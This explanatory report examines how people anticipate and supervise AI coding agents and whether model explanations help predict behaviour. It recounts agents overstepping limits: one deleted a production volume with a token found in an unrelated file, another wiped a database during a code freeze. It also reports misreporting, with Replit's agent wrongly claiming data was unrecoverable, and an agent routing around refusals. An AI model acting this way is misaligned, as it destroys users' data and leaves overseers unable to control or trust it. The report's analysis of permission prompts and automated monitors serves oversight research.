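Expecting the agent to stop was reasonable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to consult a user, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12 percent of the time. But a developer who has often seen an agent ask for a password can't be sure that it always will.

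To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a key to Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave access to everything in the account, but Crane believed it could only add and remove web domains, which was what PocketOS had created it to do. Crane says Railway never warned him. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Crane's mistake was about Railway, not the agent, and it had done no harm while people used the token only for domains.

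The agent then sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. Someone deleting it from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older interface the agent used had no such delay and didn't ask for confirmation.

PocketOS also expected its backups to survive. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and they disappeared with the database. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. He spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as their customers arrived to collect cars.

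Railway also kept disaster copies at another site and, according to Tom's Hardware, later recovered the data, apparently in full. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane's post suggests, though the recovery came too late to help the rental companies that Saturday. If PocketOS had been right about the agent stopping, the token or the backups, it would have kept its data or restored it within hours.

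Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive Git commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from its training data and the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The rule is better established, because Crane confirms that it matches the instructions his project used, but it didn't prevent the deletion.

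### How the Replit deletion compares

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. Fortune reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The application was only a demonstration, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

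Replit's agent could reach live data from a test version without finding a key, because the company was using the same database for previews, testing and the live application. Lemkin expected the freeze to protect that data, but the agent could still make changes, so the freeze can't have been a technical lock. PocketOS's written rules likewise only helped if the agent followed them.

Lemkin then made a second wrong prediction when he believed the agent's claim that he couldn't restore the data. The restore worked when he tried it himself, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Crane was also too pessimistic at first about what Railway could recover. After an accident like this, the owner of the data should ask the hosting company what it can restore rather than rely on the agent.

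Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones automatically and by working on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### What 290 reports of damaged files have in common

Two well-known accidents can't show which mistakes are common. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 reported confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone.

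In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42 percent involved harm outside the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved data that nobody could fully recover. Git often can't restore lost data, because it keeps no copies of the files listed in .gitignore.

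User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases by turning on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the user approved a prompt that gave too little information about what would happen. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, an agent might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

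Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 reports, about twice as many as weaknesses in user review, so careless users don't appear to cause most of the damage. In 56 reports, the agent failed to follow an instruction that the user had given. In half of those, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's working memory when it shortened a long session. A user who wrote "never delete anything" in the morning may not know that the agent no longer has that instruction in the afternoon.

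These counts don't measure how often agents cause damage, because people don't post complaints when an agent works normally. People also can't report losses they haven't noticed. In 83 percent of the reports that mention when the user found out, the user noticed immediately, but that share is probably lower among all accidents.

### Why people approve dangerous actions

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 percent of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behavior, yet 62.6 percent doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

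Most respondents (76.6 percent) said they took more care when an agent asked for higher privileges or for permission to write or delete. This is a sensible way to save effort when requests look as risky as they are, but it doesn't help when a harmful script looks harmless.

Those volunteers were describing themselves, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured what people did. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

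Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. The low overall figure may exaggerate the problem, since the testers had none of their own files at risk and Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse later on, because the stakes were the same throughout. Some testers may also have concluded from earlier prompts that later ones would be harmless. That would be a weak inference, because even after 50 harmless prompts, the rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as one in 17 (by the 3/n rule, at 95% confidence).

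In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone is little evidence of how carefully they read the prompts, because someone who read every one would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The 39 percent of plans that the same users reject is better evidence of attention. Users evidently do object to Claude Code's overall approach, though many probably reject a plan because they would do the job differently rather than because they see a danger.

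Refusing a request may not achieve what the user expects either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent read the password file may mean "don't do anything that needs my password", but the harness blocks only that one attempt to read the file.

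### Whether experienced users judge better or care less

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

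Anthropic takes this as a sign of better judgment. It thinks experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who had merely stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

But interruptions would probably rise even if nobody's judgment improved. Users who approve each step can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they need to interrupt only once they stop approving each step. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

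The rise in automatic approval isn't clear evidence of complacency. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may just take a while to change a setting they never liked. The comparison is also partly between heavy and lighter users. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and may have wanted more automation from the start.

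There is stronger evidence of complacency with approvals, since testers in the experiment missed more dangers as they saw more prompts. Experienced users may therefore lose little protection when they turn the prompts off. It is unknown whether watching the agent gives them any protection. Finding out would require Anthropic to report what share of harmful actions new and experienced users stopped in time.

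Even users with excellent judgment about when to step in can stop only mistakes that unfold slowly. A developer watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it, and by then Railway might already have acted on it.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid constant prompts and constant watching by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

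One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
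|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Such actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action, and this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model, but that difference was not significant after correction. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

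The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Yan's data can't explain why these participants said yes so often. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the answers came from people more willing to consider such actions. That may partly explain the high approval rate, but not the low blocking rate, which includes everything that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful.

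Only 10 of the 35 participants chose a "never" rule for private information, though it would have blocked both attempts to read that information without stopping any necessary action. Participants couldn't have known this in advance. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped a trip to the airport that the user had asked for. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might be easier to commit to, but Yan didn't test them.

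The results for the group with a model reflect users' decisions more than the automated review. The model referred all seven actions that went beyond the task to the user, and users then approved nearly half. If the system had blocked everything the model was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

Going beyond the task isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions outside the task was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 98 of the 109 people asked about it approved. Many people would be glad if a human assistant did the same. Participants may also have been more relaxed than they would be at home, since the money and messages were imaginary. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an organization can't use that feeling to judge how well a permission system protects people.

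### Which designs improve foresight and which only limit damage

Some designs give users better information before the agent acts. Claude Code can show its whole plan for approval, and users seem to scrutinize the plan more than they do single prompts. Yan suggests that a permission screen should preview which actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user. Railway says it will show more clearly how much access each token gives, which would correct a mistake like Crane's before any agent was involved.

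None of these studies tested whether such designs help users predict an agent more accurately. A plan also covers only what the model predicts. The PocketOS agent ran into its credential problem partway through the job, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume.

Fewer prompts might make each one more informative. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled from its business customers and other developers were irreversible. At that rate, a harness that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt a 500-step task about four times. But these actions can be hard to recognize. Anthropic's estimate relies on a model's classifications, and the PocketOS agent apparently treated a permanent deletion as a harmless change to staging.

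Another approach lets users inspect changes before they become final, so they don't have to predict them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. It asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the request names the file instead of the command. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, YoloFS still held the changes, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

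The final review still depends on someone reading it. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's computer. It couldn't have held back a deletion on Railway's servers, though it might have asked the user before the agent opened the file containing the token.

Other measures, like the backups for the company with the tidying agent, limit damage without changing what users expect. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through any interface, and Replit keeps its test and live databases separate so that a mistake in testing doesn't affect live data.

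In Anthropic's experiment, the model it uses for automated review blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic made automated review the default on most plans in August 2026, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

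In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than endless prompts. But he notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands got past it, and he prefers to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

Automated review can also hide the evidence that would correct a user's expectations. Cursor says its version blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and that the agent can often find another way without involving the user. Only about 7 percent of conversations are interrupted. A user whose agent tried to delete the wrong folder and was stopped may see only a finished task and conclude that the agent is careful. A short list of blocked actions at the end of each session would give that user a reason to reconsider. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9 percent wanted a lasting record of what their agents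 had done.

Delays and backups don't help with leaks, which made up 17 percent of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed. To prevent leaks, a company has to block the agent's access to confidential records before the task begins.

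## Whether explanations help users predict a model

Many AI products explain their answers, and users may hope to predict later answers from the explanations. This works only if the reasons a model gives also hold for its other answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. A user asks a language model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to answer yes about starfish. If it answers no, both answers are correct, but the explanation has misled the user about how the model would answer.

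The rule about aquatic animals is false, so a well-informed user might not rely on it. But a true explanation can mislead in the same way, and checking its facts would not warn the user. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A user who read this would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly isn't hard to find there.

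Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it correct and coherent, and faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation may still be useless for prediction. As Chen and colleagues point out, a printout of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an answer.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Suppose that in a two-phase test, people predict a model's answers with accuracy A₁ before they see its explanations and A₂ afterwards. The gain is

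A₂ − A₁.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to isolate how much explanations improve users' predictions of a model. They tested 32 undergraduates on small neural networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version of the test, students studied 16 of a network's predictions, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the other version, they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted the output after the input was edited.

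Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped users in any test. LIME, a method that lists the details that counted most toward a prediction, raised users' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 percent. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points, from 63 percent. This evidence is weak because there were 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance if no explanation helped.

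One example shows why explanations can fail to help users predict a model. A network rated a review as positive, and the explanation identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The review was then edited, replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and making other changes. Students could learn from the explanation that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but they needed to know what the network would do without that word.

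Students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate whether they would predict the network's output correctly. Chen and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (0.012) between how plausible people found GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations and how well those explanations matched the models' later answers. User ratings therefore give a deployer only weak evidence that explanations help people predict a model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), for instance, people rated written explanations of a fake-review detector well above highlighted words on all six measures, but these ratings don't show that anyone could predict the detector better.

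Chen and colleagues also measured precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the model gave the answer that people had inferred from its explanation. Precision was about 80 percent for yes-or-no questions. But the study didn't have people make predictions without explanations, so they might have made some of those predictions just as well from the original answer alone.

### What people gained and what model judges gained

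*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested both people and language models as predictors in both phases, with very different results. The 28 human volunteers made 700 predictions of GPT-4's answers in each phase. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions. The paper reports this as an improvement, but a gain this small could be due to chance or to a second look at the questions.

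Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, which in ordinary use could make them less likely to check.

The volunteers did best when the explanation included the fact that the follow-up question depended on. One volunteer read GPT-4's account of free and reduced-price school lunches and used it to predict its answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations could also distract people with details that did not matter. One volunteer saw that GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and reasoned from this that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

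The language models gained far more from the explanations. The weaker of the two became about 30 percentage points more accurate and the stronger about 15. But the models could decide that they had too little information to make a prediction. Without explanations, the weaker one was right only 40.5 percent of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, worse than random guessing, so some of its gain may come from attempting more predictions. The model judge also agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60 percent of the time, which made it a poor substitute for them.

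### When explanations helped predict newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read short profiles and answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. The seven sets of questions also covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two details, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

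A predictor that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

(A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁).

Normalized gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so an increase from 70 to 79 percent is a normalized gain of 9/30, or 30 percent. Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent. The 28 volunteers who predicted GPT-4's behavior had a normalized gain of about 5 percent.

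Some explanations were still badly misleading. In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Normalized gains were lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6 percent on average, and highest on diabetes, at 43 percent.

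The gains may be weaker evidence of the models' self-knowledge than they seem. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT, that had given the same answer. The predictors still got roughly nine tenths of the benefit. They were probably learning mostly which details of a case would affect a sensible model's answer, which is useful but won't help much when a model does something strange.

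### When explanations did not help

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behavior by running models on tens of thousands of prompts, most from real users' conversations, and having another model flag anything unexpected. For example, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. The original names had apparently led it to treat the inputs as a maximum and a minimum.

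Five language models predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behavior of two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They made these predictions with and without the Qwen models' own explanations, and the explanations did not improve the predictions.

A related test suggests why. The researchers gave the Qwen models online posts whose writers asked if they had behaved badly, along with the user's opinion. When that opinion changed a model's verdict, the model cited it as a reason in at most 1 percent of cases. A user could not have told from the explanation that a different opinion would have produced a different verdict.

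Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of thousands of such edits to train the Qwen models to explain their behavior. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations included specific claims about what would change the behavior, which were often wrong. After training, the smaller Qwen model cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had affected its behavior, but also in 82 percent of those where it hadn't.

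Explanations taken from inside a model did no better. The researchers tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labeled features, and none improved the predictions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The tools usually picked up both the detail that an edit would change and the behavior being predicted. But the researchers checked one tool's outputs for a stated causal link between the two, and found it for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

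### Why the results disagree

| What the model explained | Follow-up cases | Who predicted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general-knowledge questions | Reworded or related questions | 28 people | 2 points higher |
| The same | The same | Two language models | About 15 and 30 points higher |
| Judgments about short profiles | Similar profiles with one or two different details | Five language models | 4 to 11 points higher |
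| Unexpected responses to open-ended prompts | Edited prompts | Five language models | No gain |

The type of task probably explains most of the disagreement between the last two rows, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. A profile has a short list of details. An explanation that mentions the patient's age and chest pain shows a predictor which details to watch, and the follow-up case changes one or two details from the same list. An open-ended prompt may contain hundreds of details, and a model that has misread one of them may be unable to name it. The researchers also chose cases of unexpected behavior, where knowing what a sensible model would do helps least.

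How much an explanation helps also depends on the follow-up cases. Karvonen and colleagues used edits that an investigating model had selected as worth testing, so even those that made no difference looked plausible, and a predictor had to know which plausible cause was the real one. Other follow-ups depend on information that isn't in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues mention a model's explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, followed by a question about whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation can't help unless the predictor also knows the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

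Stronger predictors have less to gain because they can work out more on their own, and they may also apply a wrong explanation more consistently. It is less clear why people gained so little, since they were right only 61 percent of the time at first and had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps they already knew most of the facts in the explanations. They were also predicting GPT-4, an old model, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading companies' models above a modest level of ability.

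Differences between models probably don't explain why the last row shows no gain, because the smaller Qwen model that Karvonen and colleagues tested belongs to a family whose explanations did help with profiles. But a deployer can't assume that one model's results apply to another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that, for the same task, the most faithful kind of explanation differed between Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon.

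Only two of these experiments, one with 32 students and the other with 28 volunteers, measured how explanations affect people's predictions, and neither found a broad improvement. The evidence that explanations help is strongest for language models predicting other language models. That evidence is useful to a company that monitors its systems automatically, but we can infer little from it about whether explanations help a doctor or a driver predict a model.

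### Long answers and highlighted evidence

Users can't predict the exact wording of a long answer, but an explanation might help them predict its content. Limpijankit and colleagues split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into points and checked how many of the expected points appeared in its answers to similar requests. The share was 81 to 89 percent for news summaries but only 51 to 59 percent for medical suggestions. If the model recommends certain steps to someone who has been sneezing for three months, a relative with the same symptoms might get only about half of those suggestions.

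The figure for summaries probably overstates how much the explanations helped, since most people would expect a summary to mention the key event without being told. The medical figure is rough because the program that split up the explanations was correct only 57 percent of the time.

Other systems point to the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, a method called feature attribution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attributions with models' own explanations. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

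| Explanation | Increase in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| A short justification written after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential sentence or words, rewritten more fluently | 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

A single word gave GPT-5 mini too little context, and making an attribution more readable removed most of its value. The step-by-step reasoning often helped by showing what the passage did or didn't contain. In one case, it showed that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so GPT-5 mini could predict that the model would decline to give a founding date for the Eastern office.

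Much of this information was about the passage, so it also helped GPT-5 mini predict other models. With reasoning from Meta's Llama 3, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose by 24 points when it predicted Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models. The study didn't test people, and a person who had read the passage carefully might gain less.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

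An explanation may help users make better decisions by exposing a mistake in the current answer, even if it doesn't help them predict the next one. But it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model, while links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

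Links to sources may work for some reason other than people reading the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which participants opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues designed their own experiment to make checking easier. An AI system judged whether claims were true, and the two documents behind each judgment were one click away on the same screen. Each of the 208 participants saw eight judgments, half of them wrong, and chose whether to use each one or do more research.

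Everyone saw the system's certainty as a percentage. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of the uncertainty. The method for explaining uncertainty, described in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), finds passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict, then has the language model explain how they affect its certainty. Warren and colleagues expected these explanations to make people more careful with doubtful judgments.

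| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the judgment when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the judgment when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference between these rates (points) | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated helpfulness of explanation (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

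The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the system's judgments, whether right or wrong. The group with uncertainty explanations used both right and wrong judgments least often. If that small difference is real, it looks more like general caution than a better sense of when the system fails. The study was large enough to detect only medium-sized effects, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

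The uncertainty explanations could be confusing. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged it false with 31 percent certainty. A document's headline said that a professor had *not* made this claim, but the explanation treated the words quoted in the headline as support for the claim. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused."

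Far fewer participants opened all the documents when they had either kind of explanation. Reading less didn't measurably hurt their decisions in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarized the documents well enough, and some people used the documents to catch errors in the explanations. But participants who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. In a workplace, the people who most need to check the documents may be the most likely to rely on the explanation alone.

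An explanation is therefore most likely to improve a decision when it makes the AI's answer easier to check, for example by quoting and linking to the sentence that settles the question. Even then, physicians who used CORA, the assistant for skin conditions, often followed wrong advice when a cited passage only seemed to support it.

### Changing a detail instead of asking why

A user who wants to know whether a detail influenced an answer can often change that detail and ask again. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly, without trusting an explanation. For example, a doctor who wonders whether an assistant recommended a treatment because of the patient's age can enter a different age in a new conversation and compare the recommendations.

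Because a model's answers vary, one repeat may not be enough. Gemma got the range of the function wrong in 87 percent of runs. If renaming the inputs had made no difference, the chance of five correct answers in a row would have been less than 1 in 20,000, so five repeats would have been more than enough to detect the effect. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect.

This approach works only if the user suspects the right detail, and the result may not apply to other cases. It is also safe only when asking again has no consequences. Someone who wants to know whether different wording would have stopped an agent from deleting a folder can test this safely on a copy.

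## Whether warnings, confidence displays and training help

Companies print warnings under an AI system's answers, show users how confident the model is, and train the staff who will use it. Any of these measures can make people more careful without helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

The difference matters to the doctor who chooses patients for a support program. For a fifth of her patients, the system is right only 80 percent of the time. With the same gains and losses as before, accepting all its predictions gives her an average gain of 0.5 per patient. If a general warning makes her reject one prediction in five at random, her average gain falls to 0.4. If the warning instead tells her which fifth of her patients the system handles badly, and she rejects only those predictions, she relies on the system just as often but her average gain rises to 0.7.

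### General warnings

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this notice on 186 medical students. For each of three invented patients, the students chose between two diagnoses and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who didn't.

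The trial doesn't rule out a real effect in either direction, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the notice's effect runs from cutting the odds of a change by more than half to multiplying them by about 2.6. The students also took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them take much less. Anyone who uses ChatGPT has probably seen the notice many times, so the students who weren't shown it in the trial may have had it in mind anyway.

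Each case fitted both diagnoses, so the trial measured how readily students changed their minds, not whether they were right to. Although the notice includes a request to check, Blanchard and colleagues classify the trial as evidence about reliance only. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it had only 52 respondents, relied on their ratings and didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

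A longer warning can change what people think of AI in general. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Most participants read a misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, written largely by ChatGPT. Some first read a passage, called a source-focused inoculation, explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent evidence. After the article, others read either ChatGPT's usual notice or a correction that identified the article as misleading and summarized criticisms of the theory. Everyone then rated how much they trusted AI-generated content and how much they agreed with various claims, for example that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit all of society.

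| What participants read besides the article | Trust in AI content | Agreement with the article's claims |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's notice | No clear change | No clear change |
| A passage praising AI | No clear change | No clear change |
| The passage on how AI can mislead | Lower | No clear change |
| The correction | No clear change | Lower |
| The passage and the correction | Lower | Lower, and close to that of people who never read the article |

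People who read the passage were still influenced by the article, although a company that measured only trust would have counted the passage as a success. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers had become more skeptical but knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the article's arguments.

The passage may still have had a small effect. In the second experiment, it lowered agreement by 0.25 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The correction lowered agreement by 0.36 standard deviations, but a direct comparison found no clear difference between the two effects. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* tested a similar passage on 400 people, using a misleading article about sunscreen. The passage reduced belief in the article's claims, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, but neither version removed the article's influence.

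These experiments didn't test whether the warnings also made people doubt accurate articles, so even a clear drop in belief wouldn't show that people had become better at judging accuracy. There is some reason to expect that the warnings would do this, since Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate whether or not the headlines were true.

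Repetition may weaken a warning further. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a fixed disclaimer under every piece of advice, cautions that its effect may not last in long-term use. The paper mentions showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely as an alternative. This would give users information about the specific answer they are reading, but the developer would need to know when errors are likely.

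### How confidence gets lost on the way to the user

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability is often a fair guide to whether the answer it picks is right. Most users never see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users miss as a result.

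The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities on two measures. The first was calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If people give a group of answers a 90 percent chance of being right and 60 percent are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points.

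The other measure was discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored 75 to 78 percent, and the people reading their explanations scored 59 to 60 percent. People's calibration was also worse than the models', mainly because they overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

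Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest had a median of 9 words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants seem to have taken length as a sign of accuracy, so a company that makes its assistant's answers more thorough may also be making the wrong ones more convincing.

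In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence followed the wording, even though the researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were closer to the model's.

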